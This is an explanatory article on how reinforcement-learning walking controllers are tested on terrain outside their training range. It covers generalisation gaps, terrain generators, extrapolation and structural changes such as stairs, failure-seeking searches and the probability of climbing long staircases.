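# Testing reinforcement-learning agents on out-of-distribution terrain

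## What is an out-of-distribution terrain test?

An out-of-distribution terrain test measures how well a walking controller handles ground that its training could not have included. The controller is trained by reinforcement learning, which means it improves at a task by trial and error, usually in simulation. A separate program generates the simulated ground, using only the kinds of obstacles someone wrote into it and only up to a certain step height and gap width. Real ground is not bound by these limits, so researchers also test the trained controller on terrain outside them.

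*Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) gives a simple example. The researchers trained a two-legged figure in a two-dimensional world to walk over bumps, pits and stumps (upright blocks it has to step over). Five numbers described each training terrain, and none of them related to stairs. The researchers then tested the trained figure on a staircase of five steps. With the best of the three training methods they compared, it crossed the staircase in 12% of attempts and rough ground in 73%.

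### How a walker learns

The figure comes from BipedalWalker, a task in Gymnasium, a public library of simulated tasks. According to Gymnasium's *Bipedal Walker* documentation, the simulation supplies 24 numbers at every time step, including the tilt and speed of the body, the positions and speeds of the joints, whether each leg touches the ground, and ten distance readings of the surroundings. The *policy* is the function that turns these 24 numbers into four, one for each hip and knee motor. Parker-Holder and colleagues used a small neural network with two hidden layers of 64 units as the policy. An "agent" or "controller" is a body run by such a policy.

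After each action, the simulation also gives a *reward*, a number that scores the result. The walker gains points for moving forward, up to a little over 300 for reaching the far end. It loses a few points for motor effort and 100 for a fall. An *episode* is one attempt, which starts with the walker standing at the left edge and ends when its body hits the ground, it passes the right edge, or time runs out. The sum of an episode's rewards is its *return*. Training adjusts the network, here over more than a billion time steps, so that actions that led to high returns become more likely.

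A program called the *generator* creates the terrain from a list of parameters and a random seed. In BipedalWalker, for example, the parameters set the minimum and maximum stump size. The seed is an integer that fixes the remaining random choices, such as the exact size of each stump. The same parameters and seed always produce the same terrain, which is called a *level*. A parameter's *training range* is the interval of values it could take during training.

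The simplest way to choose training levels is *domain randomisation*, which draws them at random from the whole training range. A *curriculum* uses a more selective rule, often starting with easy levels and making them harder as the agent improves. The curriculum of Parker-Holder and colleagues keeps levels on which the agent seems to fall well short of what is possible, makes small random changes to them, and keeps the changed versions that pass the same check. Both methods are limited to levels the generator can build, so a curriculum can make tall stumps more frequent but cannot add stairs if the generator has none.

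### Training contexts and test contexts

Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) describe a general form of this arrangement in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The usual mathematical model of a reinforcement-learning task is the Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward rule and a transition rule. The transition rule gives the probability of each next state from the current state and action alone. A *contextual* Markov decision process adds a context *c*, which may affect the transition rule, the reward, the starting state and the observations. For terrain, *c* is the parameter list and the seed.

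The one restriction is that the context stays fixed within an episode. If the walker is in state *s* on terrain *c* and takes action *a*, then

$$T\big((s', c') \mid (s, c), a\big) = 0 \quad \text{whenever } c' \neq c.$$

The context, and so the kind of terrain, stays fixed during an episode, and each new episode's context is drawn from a distribution *p(c)*. The policy need not receive the context as an input. For example, the two-legged walker gets range readings of the stump in front of it but never the stump-height parameter.

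Let *C* be the set of all contexts under consideration. An experimenter picks a training set and a test set from it. For the staircase test *C* has to include terrains with stairs, the test set consists of them, and the training set has none. Write *R*(π, *C*<sub>train</sub>) for the average return of a policy π over training contexts and *R*(π, *C*<sub>test</sub>) for its average over test contexts. The *generalisation gap* is the difference:

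$$\text{GenGap}(\pi) = R(\pi, C_{\text{train}}) - R(\pi, C_{\text{test}}).$$

A walker that averages 280 points on its training levels and 60 on staircases has a gap of 220 points. The gap is of little use without the test score, because a walker that falls over everywhere has a gap near zero.

The test is *zero-shot* if the policy gets no further training on the test terrain, though Kirk and colleagues allow a policy with memory to adjust its behaviour within a single episode, for instance after a first stumble. Their scheme is still the common one; *Before We Adapt* (2026) describes most work on zero-shot generalisation as using contextual models. *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (2026) uses the same scheme but splits the test set into interpolation and extrapolation parts.

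### Five ways a test level can be new

That refinement matters because "not used in training" covers very different things. Take a generator with two parameters, step height and gap width. It can build steps up to 12 cm high or gaps up to 30 cm wide, but it never puts both in one level. A training run uses a fixed collection of its levels, with steps of 4, 8 and 12 cm and gaps of 10, 20 and 30 cm, and the seed decides where along the track they lie. Five test levels might then look like this:

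| Kind of test level | Step height | Gap width | Could the generator have built it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New seed | 8 cm | none | Yes |
| Interpolation | 10 cm | none | Yes |
| Unseen combination | 4 cm | 10 cm | No, it never mixes steps and gaps |
| Extrapolation | 16 cm | none | No, its steps end at 12 cm |
| New kind of feature | none | none, but a 20° ramp | No, it has no ramps |

The new seed only moves familiar steps to new places, which reveals whether the policy has memorised where to lift its feet. The 10 cm step lies between two trained heights. The third level combines the lowest trained step with the narrowest trained gap. Neither is hard alone, but the walker may now have to land from one and take off for the other in the same stride. The 16 cm step is higher than any in training, and no setting of the two parameters describes the ramp.

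All five levels are *held-out*, since none was in the training collection. Only the last three are strictly *out-of-distribution*, meaning that the training generator could not have produced them. The 16 cm step is an example of *parameter extrapolation*, where a feature seen in training takes a value beyond the training range. The mixed level and the ramp are *structural changes*.

Kirk and colleagues expect the difficulty to rise in roughly the order of the table. They doubt that standard reinforcement learning can handle the hardest cases, because nothing in training gives a policy a reason to respond correctly to values it has never encountered. They argue this rather than measure it, but part of the argument has experimental support. Packer, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, varied physical properties such as motor power and body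 density in six simulated tasks. For one two-legged runner, motor power ranged from 0.70 to 1.10 in training, and the extreme test values ran from 0.50 to 0.70 and from 1.10 to 1.30. Averaged over the six tasks, a standard learning algorithm succeeded in about 71% of episodes with fresh values from the training ranges. Its combined score on tests outside the training conditions was about 48%. The size of the drop depends partly on the ranges, which the experimenters chose by hand so that a policy trained at one fixed setting would struggle in the training ranges and fail in the extreme ones. The experiments varied the body and the physics but not the terrain.

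### How researchers use the labels

Published papers use these terms less strictly. *TRACED* (2025) lists six "held-out" terrains for the two-legged walker, ranging from gentle slopes to a five-step staircase, but the label doesn't make clear which of them the training generator could have built. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization with a SPARC* (2025), which deals with simulated racing cars, calls its held-out set of contexts "out-of-distribution", using the two terms interchangeably. Recent robot papers tend to be more specific. *ViSiR-Parkour* (2026) uses "out-of-distribution" for both new terrain types and new configurations of known ones. *Watch Your Step* (2026) reports that a real humanoid robot crossed a 0.55 m gap and went down a 0.6 m drop, both outside its training distribution.

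The label "out-of-distribution" also doesn't specify what changed. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* that it means only that test conditions differ from training conditions. A staircase changes how the body moves in response to a motor command, while a fault in the range sensor changes the input the policy receives. Both tests are called out-of-distribution, but a good result on one is no evidence about the other.

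Whether the staircase is out-of-distribution depends on the levels used in training. Parker-Holder and colleagues also trained walkers with a larger generator of eight parameters, three of them for stairs. It could build flights of up to nine steps, each up to 5 units high. The test staircase has five steps of 2 units, so it is well within the training range for these walkers, although it is out-of-distribution for those trained with the smaller generator.

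### Impossible terrain and rare terrain

A test terrain can lie within the training range even if the agent never practised on anything similar. *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?* (Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas, 2026) compares fourteen ways of choosing training levels on five simulated four-legged robots. The training generator has eight parameters, which control slope, stairs, bumps, gaps and blocks. Its upward steps are at most 5 cm high, scaled to the size of the robot. The paper's "OOD suite" of test terrains includes upward staircases with steps of 2, 4, 6 and 8 cm. The generator cannot produce the 6 and 8 cm steps, but the 2 and 4 cm steps are within its range, as are all the downward staircases in the suite, so the paper uses "OOD" more broadly than the strict definition.

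Yet the 2 cm and 4 cm staircases are hardly familiar ground. Domain randomisation draws all eight parameters independently, so a training level with stairs nearly always has a slope, bumps, gaps and blocks as well, while the test staircases stand alone. A rough calculation from the published ranges gives an idea of how rare that is. Count a level as "stairs alone" if its slope is within 1° of flat and if its bumps, gaps and blocks are each in the lowest twentieth of their range. The chance of drawing such a level with upward steps between 2 and 4 cm is

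$$\frac{2}{38} \times \left(\frac{1}{20}\right)^3 \times \frac{2}{13} \approx \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000}.$$

A training run goes through about 104,000 levels for three of the five robots and fewer for the other two. Even for those three, about nine in ten runs would never include one such level.

The boundary also depends on the training method. One of the fourteen methods shrinks every level to a tenth of its drawn size, so its highest upward steps measure half a centimetre, and even the 2 cm staircase is impossible under that method.

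The set of values that a distribution can produce is its *support*, and *Pessimistic Latent Task-aware Optimization for Robust Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses "out-of-support" for tests on values outside that set. In one of these tests, the training speeds lie between 1.1 and 3.0 and the test speeds are below 0.5 or above 3.6. *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (2025) notes that reinforcement learning has no settled definition of "out-of-distribution", and counts rare events as out-of-distribution too. The distinction affects how developers can respond when a robot fails. If the terrain was merely rare in training, they can try generating it more often, but if the generator could not produce it, they have to change the generator or hope that the skill carries over.

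### Why the training score is not enough

Two walkers trained on steps of up to 12 cm might clear them in different ways. One uses its range readings to set how high it lifts each foot, while the other lifts its feet 13 cm on every stride. Both clear every step the generator can build, and their average returns differ only by the small penalty for extra motor effort. Nobody could tell from those returns which walker has a general skill and which has a habit that happens to fit the generator. A 16 cm step would distinguish them, provided their legs can reach that high, because the second walker would still lift its feet only 13 cm.

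Real policies pick up habits like this. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Level Automatic Curriculum Learning for Legged Locomotion on Unstructured Terrain*, argue that policies trained on parameterised terrain "can overadapt to near-fixed perceptual patterns". They trained on routes across irregular terrain maps instead. Compared with a handcrafted curriculum, this raised success by up to 39.74% when the robot approached the same type of obstacle from different directions. Even a change as small as the angle of approach was enough to reveal a difference between the two training methods.

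On messier ground the difference can be much larger. *FCTS* (2026) reports that four-legged robots handle standard parkour obstacles well, but that the strongest existing method succeeded in only 28.4% of attempts on a medium-difficulty simulated course built from scans of real construction sites. A new curriculum, which generated training terrain from the places where the policy had failed, raised the success rate to 85.8%.

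## How do you build terrain beyond the training range?

Researchers usually build terrain that could not have appeared in training by changing the training generator's parameters. They have to choose the new values carefully, because the parameters interact and the program has limits of its own. The four-legged robot benchmark of Gilewicz and colleagues is a good example, since its whole generator fits into one formula.

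### A generator, term by term

Each level is a square patch of ground that extends 3 m from its centre, and the program stores one height every 5 cm. (Lengths here are for a robot of reference size.) The robot starts in the middle, on a flat disc with a radius of 0.55 m, and the terrain fades in over the next 0.2 m. Let *r* be a point's distance from the centre, and let δ = max(*r* − 0.75 m, 0) be its distance beyond the fade-in zone. The height of the ground at that point is

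$$h(x,y) = \tau(r)\Big[\tan(\phi)\,\delta + h_s\Big[\frac{\delta}{w_s}\Big] + A\,n_\lambda(x,y) + h_b\,b_c(x,y) - D\,\mathbf{1}\big[\delta>0,\ (\delta \bmod P)<g\big]\Big].$$

The factor τ(*r*) rises from 0 at the edge of the disc to 1 at the end of the fade-in zone. The first term inside the large brackets is a slope of angle φ, which climbs or falls steadily away from the centre. The second makes stairs of height *h<sub>s</sub>* and width *w<sub>s</sub>*. Its inner bracket turns δ/*w<sub>s</sub>* into a whole number of steps, so the ground rises in jumps. The third adds smooth bumps of amplitude *A*, using a random field *n* with values between −1 and 1 and control points λ apart. The fourth adds blocks in a similar way, but each cell of size *c* has one constant height, up to *h<sub>b</sub>*. The last term digs trenches by lowering the ground by *D* over the first *g* centimetres of every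 stretch of length *P*. The symbol **1** equals 1 where the condition in its brackets holds and 0 elsewhere.

For example, a level might have a 10° slope, steps 3 cm high and 30 cm wide, bumps of 4 cm and blocks of 2 cm. At a point 1.65 m from the centre, δ is 0.90 m, so the slope contributes 15.9 cm and the three steps 9 cm. If the bump field is 0.5 there and the block field is −1, the bumps add 2 cm and the blocks remove 2 cm. The point is halfway along its 60 cm stretch, well clear of any trench, so the ground there is 24.9 cm high.

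The trench depth *D* and spacing *P* are constants, fixed at 15 cm and 60 cm, and are not among the eight parameters. The benchmark's test trenches are 10 cm deep and 50 cm apart, with widths of 5, 10, 15 and 20 cm. The maximum width in training is 6 cm. Even the 5 cm trench is therefore out-of-distribution because of its depth and spacing, although its width is within the training range. Constants in the code limit the training levels just as published ranges do, but they are easier to overlook.

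The program also cuts off all heights at 30 cm above or below the starting level, so raising the step height shortens the staircase. A flight of 5 cm steps climbs for six steps and then turns flat. With 8 cm steps, the fourth is cut to 6 cm and the flight ends there. Higher steps are also steeper, because the simulated surface is a straight ramp between neighbouring points on the 5 cm grid. A 5 cm step becomes a 45° ramp along the grid lines, and an 8 cm step becomes a 58° ramp.

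### Turning the difficulty past 1

Gilewicz and colleagues rescale each parameter to a number between 0 and 1 and write the eight numbers together as θ. One particular setting, θ<sub>flat</sub>, gives flat ground. They make a level easier by moving it towards that setting:

$$\theta_d = \theta_{\text{flat}} + d\,(\theta - \theta_{\text{flat}}).$$

At *d* = 0 the ground is flat, and at *d* = 1 the level is unchanged. Heights, slopes and gaps have a flat value of zero, so at *d* = 0.25 a 4 cm step becomes 1 cm high. Widths have no effect on flat ground, and the researchers set their flat value to the middle of the range, 37.5 cm. A 15 cm wide step therefore becomes about 32 cm wide at *d* = 0.25.

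The benchmark uses values of *d* from 0 to 1, but nothing in the formula stops there. With *d* above 1, the level moves away from flat, past its original values. Applied to the whole training range, *d* = 1.2 gives these limits:

| Parameter | Training range | Flat value | Range at *d* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope | −20° to 18° | 0° | −24° to 21.6° |
| Step height | −8 to 5 cm | 0 cm | −9.6 to 6 cm |
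| Step width | 15 to 60 cm | 37.5 cm | 10.5 to 64.5 cm |
| Bump amplitude | 0 to 10 cm | 0 cm | 0 to 12 cm |
| Bump wavelength | 20 to 100 cm | 60 cm | 12 to 108 cm |
| Gap width | 0 to 6 cm | 0 cm | 0 to 7.2 cm |
| Block height | 0 to 6 cm | 0 cm | 0 to 7.2 cm |
| Block size | 15 to 60 cm | 37.5 cm | 10.5 to 64.5 cm |

Some of the new values probably make the ground easier, since a 64.5 cm step leaves more room for the feet than any step in training. *d* also has an upper limit, because the shortest bump wavelength reaches zero at *d* = 1.5 and the narrowest step width at about *d* = 1.67, and beyond those values the formula gives negative lengths.

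A value of *d* above 1 doesn't guarantee an out-of-distribution level either. A 4 cm step at *d* = 1.2 is 4.8 cm high, which is still within the training range. If a researcher draws θ at random from the whole range and scales it by 1.2, each parameter in effect comes from a range 20% wider than before. The chance that one parameter stays inside its old range is 1/1.2, and the chance that all eight do is

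$$\left(\frac{1}{1.2}\right)^8 \approx 0.23.$$

About 23% of the "extended" levels could have appeared in training. On average, a level has 8 × (1 − 1/1.2), or 1.33, parameters out of range. About 37% of the levels have exactly one parameter out of range, 26% have two and 13% have three or more. All eight are out of range in roughly one level in 1.7 million.

An average over such a test can hide a complete failure. Upward steps higher than 5 cm occur in only about 6% of the levels, because they take up 1 cm of a range that is now 15.6 cm long. A policy that fell on all of them would lower its average by about 6 points at most. Researchers can avoid this by discarding the levels inside the old ranges and reporting success separately for each parameter that is outside its old range.

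### A 20% extension that was nearer 10%

Castillo, Lodha and Hereid (2025), in *Learning Terrain Aware Bipedal Locomotion via Reduced Dimensional Perceptual Representations*, widened all their ranges together. They trained and tested in simulation with Digit, a two-legged robot made by Agility Robotics. The policy chooses where to place the feet using the state of the body and a height map of the ground ahead, which a separate network compresses from 800 numbers to 16.

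In the main evaluation, the researchers ran at least 200 trials on each type of terrain and counted a trial as a success if the robot walked for nine seconds without falling. The policy succeeded in more than 80% of trials on every type. They then extended the generator's limits and tested again without retraining the compression network.

| Terrain | Parameter | Training limits | Extended limits |
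|---|---|---|---|
| Stairs | Step length | 0.30 to 0.50 m | 0.25 to 0.55 m |
| Stairs | Step height | 0.05 to 0.25 m | 0.025 to 0.275 m |
| Hills | Maximum amplitude | 0.30 to 0.40 | 0.26 to 0.44 |
| Hills | Octaves (layers of detail) | 5 to 15 | 3.5 to 16.5 |
| Slopes | Tilt about each axis | −0.20 to 0.20 | −0.22 to 0.22 |
| Square steps | Maximum size | 0.30 to 0.50 m | 0.25 to 0.55 m |
| Square steps | Maximum height | 0.15 to 0.25 m | 0.125 to 0.275 m |

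Success stayed high on hills and square steps and dropped slightly on slopes and stairs. Castillo and colleagues attribute the drop on stairs to higher steps and wider gaps, which leave less room for the foot and strain the robot's physical limits. They attribute the drop on slopes to the foot landing flat on sloped ground. The result on hills is weaker evidence than it looks, because even a blind version of the policy, which always received a map of flat ground, coped with hills within the training limits.

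The researchers write that they raised the upper bounds by 20%, but their table of limits shows a 10% rise for every parameter. The highest stair step, for example, rose from 0.25 m to 0.275 m, so Digit was never tested on the 0.30 m steps that a 20% rise would imply. They also reduced each lower bound by the same amount, so the extended range includes steps lower than any in training. Perhaps the 20% is the sum of the two changes, each a tenth of the upper bound. As a share of the original range, the increase runs from 10% for slopes to 80% for the amplitude of hills.

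The difficulty of the test also depends on how step sizes were distributed within the limits. In training, step heights came from a normal distribution with a mean of 0.15 m and a standard deviation of 0.1 m, cut off at the limits. If the extended test kept this distribution and moved only the cut-offs, about 7% of its staircases had steps higher than 0.25 m, and about 68% had both step height and step length within the training limits. Failing on every staircase with steps above 0.25 m would then have lowered the success rate by about 7 percentage points, while the margin of error for a success rate of 80% over 200 trials is 5 or 6 points. A slight drop in the average could therefore reflect anything from a mild weakness on high steps to total failure on them. To tell these apart, other researchers would need the exact limits, the distribution within them and the results by step height.

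### Raising one parameter at a time

Results are much easier to interpret when only one parameter changes. Gilewicz and colleagues increase the size of one feature in six equal stages, keep the rest of the ground flat, and test each stage on 64 levels with different seeds. The policy's *capability envelope* for that feature is the largest size it still passes in half of its attempts. The stages stop at the end of the training range, so they can't show how large the envelope is for a policy that passes the last one. To test extrapolation, a researcher would add stages beyond that range.

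Performance can drop very sharply beyond the training range. *Walking, Rolling, and Beyond* (2025) describes a small robot modelled on TARS, the slab-shaped machine in *Interstellar*. Its developers trained a policy to roll on flat ground, then tested it on uneven ground. The robot rolled steadily with height variations of ±1.0 cm, succeeded about a quarter of the time at ±1.25 to 1.5 cm, and failed above that. Averaging the results over a wide range of roughness would have blurred this boundary. When the developers trained on uneven ground from the start, the policy consistently learned to walk instead, so the test measured only the limit of the rolling gait.

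A ramp cannot reveal failures caused by combinations of terrain features. A robot may climb 4 cm steps and a 10° slope separately but fall when the steps are on the slope. There are many possible pairs, and each needs its own grid of values, so a full set of ramps soon becomes impractical.

### Testing the corners

The opposite approach pushes every parameter out of range at once. Packer and colleagues used it in 2018, in one of the early systematic studies of generalisation in reinforcement learning. Each of their six tasks had two or three adjustable physical parameters and came in three versions:

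- In the Deterministic version, every parameter kept its default value.
- In the Random version, each parameter took a random value from an interval around the default. With two parameters, these intervals form a rectangle.
- In the Extreme version, each parameter took a value just below or just above its Random interval. With two parameters, this gives four small rectangles at the corners of the first one.

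With three parameters, as for the two-legged runner, there are eight such corners.

The researchers compared six algorithms. A2C and PPO are standard learning methods. EPOpt, added to either of them, trains on the episodes with the lowest returns in order to make the policy more robust. RL², also added to either, gives the policy a memory so that it can adapt to the conditions it meets. Each policy trained on one version and faced 1,000 test episodes on each version, or 1,000 two-episode trials for RL². Packer and colleagues reduced the results to three scores, averaged here over the six tasks:

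| Algorithm | Default (%) | Interpolation (%) | Extrapolation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | 78.1 | 76.6 | 63.7 |
| PPO | 78.2 | 70.6 | 48.4 |
| EPOpt with A2C | 2.5 | 7.7 | 2.4 |
| EPOpt with PPO | 85.4 | 85.2 | 59.3 |
| RL² with A2C | 45.8 | 46.3 | 33.5 |
| RL² with PPO | 22.2 | 29.9 | 21.4 |

(The RL² rows use a recurrent network and the others a feed-forward one.)

The default score is for training and testing on the Deterministic version, and interpolation is for training and testing on Random. Extrapolation is the geometric mean of three train-to-test results: Deterministic to Random, Deterministic to Extreme, and Random to Extreme. Only the last measures how a policy with varied training performs on Extreme, and the combined score doesn't show that result separately. The geometric mean is also zero if any of the three results is zero.

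Plain A2C extrapolated best on average, and results from the specialized methods were mostly disappointing. EPOpt improved PPO in the three tasks with continuous actions, including both running tasks, but made it worse in the other three. Results also varied widely between tasks. PPO's success rate in Hopper, a one-legged jumping task, fell from 85.5% in the default setting to 39.7% for interpolation and 10.4% for extrapolation, while A2C still scored 93.6% for extrapolation in a pole-balancing task.

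Corners are harder to use for terrain. In the generator above, bump amplitude, gap width and block height start at zero, so they can only extend upwards. The other five parameters can extend in both directions, which leaves 2<sup>5</sup> = 32 corners. Many of these combine a steep slope with high steps, large bumps and wide gaps. On three of the benchmark's five robots, no policy passed more than 5% of random full-difficulty levels, so going further into such corners would produce little except failures and could hardly distinguish good policies from bad ones. Some corners may be impossible for any controller of the same body.

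### Training level against test level

A policy may succeed less often on harder terrain because the terrain is unfamiliar or because it is hard for any policy. Researchers can separate these causes by training a policy at each of several difficulty levels and testing every policy at every level. The results form a matrix with one row per training level and one column per test level. The terrain is the same within a column, so differences there come from training.

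Ma, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Imitation Learning*, built such a matrix for a simulated Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot. They were studying springs that do part of the leg motors' work, and they used seven grades of terrain, the easiest of which is flat. Grade 1 has bumps of 2.0 to 2.9 cm, while grade 6 has bumps of up to 7.3 cm, boxes of up to 15 cm and stairs with steps of up to 17 cm. Policies trained on easy grades followed the commanded speed much less accurately on hard ground, while those trained on hard grades stayed accurate on every grade. But training on hard terrain made the springs less useful. On flat ground, they replaced 95% of the motor power for the policy trained there, but only 28% for the one trained on grade 6.

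Three features of the experiment make the matrix harder to interpret, however. Every policy started from the same one, which had already trained on all the grades up to the sixth, so the terrain in the hard columns was not new to any of them. The researchers also penalised energy use 20 times as heavily on flat ground as on grade 6, so the rows differ in reward as well as terrain. Finally, stairs first appear at grade 4, where the bumps and boxes also get larger, so if performance dropped between grades 3 and 4, we could not tell which change was responsible.

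### Searching for terrain that makes the agent fall

All the designs so far fix the test levels in advance. A search instead uses the results of earlier tests to choose the next ones. *MDPFuzz* (Pang, Yuan and Wang, 2021) adapted fuzzing, a software-testing technique that runs a program on many small variations of its inputs and checks for crashes. Its test subjects included a publicly available policy for BipedalWalker, the two-dimensional walker, and a fall counted as a crash.

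The program starts with a pool of random levels. It picks one, favoring levels where a small change had a large effect on the return, and alters the sequence of flat ground, stairs, stumps and other features. Then it runs the walker on the altered level. If the walker falls, the program records the level. Otherwise, it adds the level to the pool if the return was lower than before or the walker's movements were unlike those in earlier runs. Two statistical models estimate how unusual the movements were. In 12 hours, the program tried about 6,600 altered levels and recorded about 124 falls.

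Pang and colleagues wanted to find only falls that a better policy could have avoided, so they kept the start of each level flat and put flat ground between obstacles. This makes the levels plausible but doesn't prove that all of them are passable. Their search rearranged existing kinds of ground without making the obstacles larger. A search goes beyond the training range only if the researcher lets it, and many of the failures it finds may occur on levels that were possible but rare in training.

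In *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, Mazouni, Gotlieb and colleagues (2025) checked the method and found several errors in the original code. In the BipedalWalker version, about 20% of the alterations changed nothing, but fixing this did not affect the result. The original simulation also left some of its randomness uncontrolled, so the same level could produce a fall in one run and not in the next. The team rewrote the program, fixed the seeds and compared three methods on seven tasks, with 5,000 tests each: random testing, the full search, and a simpler search without the statistical models used to detect unusual movements. Both searches found more failures than random testing in six of the seven tasks. The statistical models did not help, since the simpler search always found at least as many failures as the full one and usually took less than half the time.

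Search is therefore a good way to find weaknesses, but it does not measure a failure rate. The 124 falls in 6,600 attempts come from levels that the program chose because earlier versions of those levels had gone badly, so there is no reason to expect the same proportion on terrain drawn at random. Comparisons between policies have a similar problem, because a set of levels on which policy A fell will make A look worse than a policy B that was not used in the search.

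One way to build harder terrain is to search for it without involving any policy. Zhang and Yang (2022), in *Generating a Terrain-Robustness Benchmark for Legged Locomotion*, started from elevation maps of the United States with one reading about every 30 m. They shrank patches nearly 7 km across to less than 6 m, with a maximum height of 25 cm, on the theory that natural terrain looks similar at different scales. One neural network learned to generate similar landscapes from a list of peaks and pits, and a second learned which lists produce difficult terrain. The difficulty score combines slopes, edges and roughness, with slopes counting for half. Ordinary generated landscapes scored between 0.02 and 0.05, and the search reached 0.08.

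Every policy can then be tested on the same levels, which were chosen without using any of the policies. But the score measures the shape of the ground, not whether robots fall on it. Zhang and Yang chose it for a prototype and mention testing actual policies as an alternative. Their landscapes also have no list of step heights and gap widths to compare with a training range, so it is hard to tell whether a landscape is out-of-distribution for a given robot.

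Tests based on actual failures are still uncommon for legged robots. *Generating Diverse Challenging Terrains for Legged Robots Using Quality-Diversity Algorithm* (2025) identifies only a few earlier studies that set out to generate failure cases for these robots. It uses a quality-diversity algorithm, which keeps the best example found in each of many categories, to collect different kinds of difficult terrain instead of many copies of one.

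Developers can also feed failures back into training. In *FCTS*, the location of a fall, the way the episode ended and the robot's state guide the next round of terrain. Terrain found this way becomes part of the training set, so it can no longer serve as a test. *FCTS* therefore kept one site out of both the search and the training, and used it to compare three policies that started from the same pre-trained network and followed the same route.

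## What makes stairs and other new structures a different test?

No setting of the training terrain's parameters will produce a new structure such as a staircase, so researchers have to code it separately. It is then hard to say how far the test is from training. A 16 cm step is 4 cm above a training limit of 12 cm, but there is no similar measure of how far a staircase is from a stump.

### Three kinds of structural change

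A researcher can add a new type of feature, such as stairs for a walker that has trained only on stumps and pits.

A test can also keep the familiar features but arrange them differently. *Watch Your Step*, for example, trained its humanoid robot partly on boxes laid out on a 45 cm grid. A policy could do well there by matching its stride to the grid, and scattering the same boxes irregularly would reveal this. Stairs can be rearranged too. *Learning Transferability* (2026) trained simulated robot dogs on U-shaped stairs, where the robot has to turn between flights, and found that these posed difficulties that other stair layouts did not.

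The third option is to combine features that training kept apart, such as gaps on a slope. Hollow stairs similarly combine steps with open gaps between the treads.

Kirk and colleagues connect such tests to two ideas from research on language. *Systematicity* is the ability to recombine known parts and rules, and *productivity* is the ability to go beyond the lengths seen in training. For an agent that stacks blocks, systematicity means building new configurations, and productivity means handling more blocks. Gaps on a slope and rearranged boxes therefore test systematicity, while a much longer staircase tests productivity. A new type of terrain feature fits neither idea well, because the agent has no known part to recombine or extend.

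The difficulty of a new combination depends on whether the features ever varied together in training. Kirk and colleagues describe an agent that trains sometimes with friction between 0.5 and 1 while gravity stays at 1, and sometimes with gravity between 0.5 and 1 while friction stays at 1. A test with both at 0.5 uses only familiar values, but the agent has never experienced both changes at once. They expect the agent to do better if friction and gravity varied together in training, even over a narrower range than in the test.

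The terrain generator used in training determines which kind of change a test involves, if any. Gilewicz and colleagues' generator adds its features together, so gaps on a slope are normal training terrain. The generator in *Blind Bipedal Stair Traversal via Sim-to-Real Reinforcement Learning* (Siekmann, Green and colleagues, 2021) builds flights of one to eight steps, so a flight of twelve would be a simple case of parameter extrapolation for that robot.

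### Why researchers test on stairs

Robots are worth testing on stairs because stairs are common in buildings and put unusual demands on a walking policy. A foot that swings 1 cm too low lands slightly early on a slope, but on a staircase it hits the riser, the vertical face of the step.

*Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain* (Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues, 2020) measured how high ANYmal, a four-legged robot with a blind controller, raised its feet as it walked. On flat ground, its front feet reached at most 12.9 and 13.6 cm, which is too low for the 16.8 cm step in one of the tests. The robot still got over the step because the policy had learned a reflex that lifted a front foot higher when it caught on the step. The left foot rose as high as 22.5 cm and the right as high as 18.5 cm.

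Training on flat ground does little to encourage such a reflex. Siekmann and colleagues trained policies for Cassie, a two-legged robot that also walks blind. Those trained only on flat ground almost never climbed a simulated flight of five 17 cm steps, though they sometimes descended one. Descending is probably easier because the foot has no riser to clear.

Stairs also restrict where the foot can land. Montenegro, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Your Steps*, trained a simulated humanoid to place its feet on targets supplied by a separate planner. In training, pillars moved to the height of each target, up to 15 cm above or below the other foot. The test course had five steps up, a landing and five steps down, and the robot made 100 attempts at each size of step:

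| Step height | Success with 30 cm treads | Success with 37.5 cm treads |
|---|---|---|
| 8 cm | 95% | 100% |
| 11 cm | 60% | 99% |
| 12 cm | 56% | 88% |
| 13 cm | 12% | 46% |

Every step height in the table is within the training range, so the failures don't come from extrapolating to new heights. Short treads force the foot to rise almost vertically, and a small placement error then makes it hit the next riser. On 13 cm steps, the robot fell after hitting a riser in 70 attempts with short treads and 23 with long ones. Falls from loss of balance rose from 18 with short treads to 31 with long ones, which Montenegro and colleagues attribute to the wider stance that long treads require.

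The same policy also climbed a spiral staircase, with each step turned 10° from the last. With 12 cm steps and 30 cm treads, success fell from 56% on the straight course to 14% on the spiral, even though the spiral had no descent.

A walker that stumbles over a stump often has flat ground beyond it to regain its balance. On a staircase, the next edge comes one stride later, and a badly placed foot makes that stride harder. *SOLO* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about long routes, where a robot's errors persist and compound instead of being reset after each short trial.

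### From one step to a whole staircase

Repetition makes even a fairly reliable walker likely to fall eventually. Suppose it passes each step with probability *p*, whatever happened on the steps before. It then passes *n* steps with probability *p<sup>n</sup>*. For *p* = 0.95,

$$0.95^5 \approx 0.77 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.95^{18} \approx 0.40.$$

The same walker would climb 33 steps 18% of the time and 100 steps less than 1% of the time. Current humanoids can climb flights of this length. *Explicit Stair Geometry Conditioning for Robust Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) reports an outdoor climb of 33 consecutive steps, and Sun and colleagues report more than 100 in one run. These climbs suggest a success rate per step well above 95%, but a single climb is weak evidence, because a robot that succeeded on only 91% of steps would still climb 33 in a row about once in 22 attempts.

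The calculation also assumes that the steps are independent, which is doubtful. The steps in a flight usually have similar heights, so a policy that lifts its feet high enough for the first will probably do so for the rest. In the tests of Siekmann and colleagues, success depended heavily on speed. Robots fell more often when they moved slowly, perhaps because they lacked the momentum to get past a badly placed foot, and also when they moved fast. Since speed carries over from step to step, a robot may do well or badly on the whole flight. Policies with memory also did far better than those without, so experience on the first steps may help on later ones. But if errors build up, each step is riskier than the one before.

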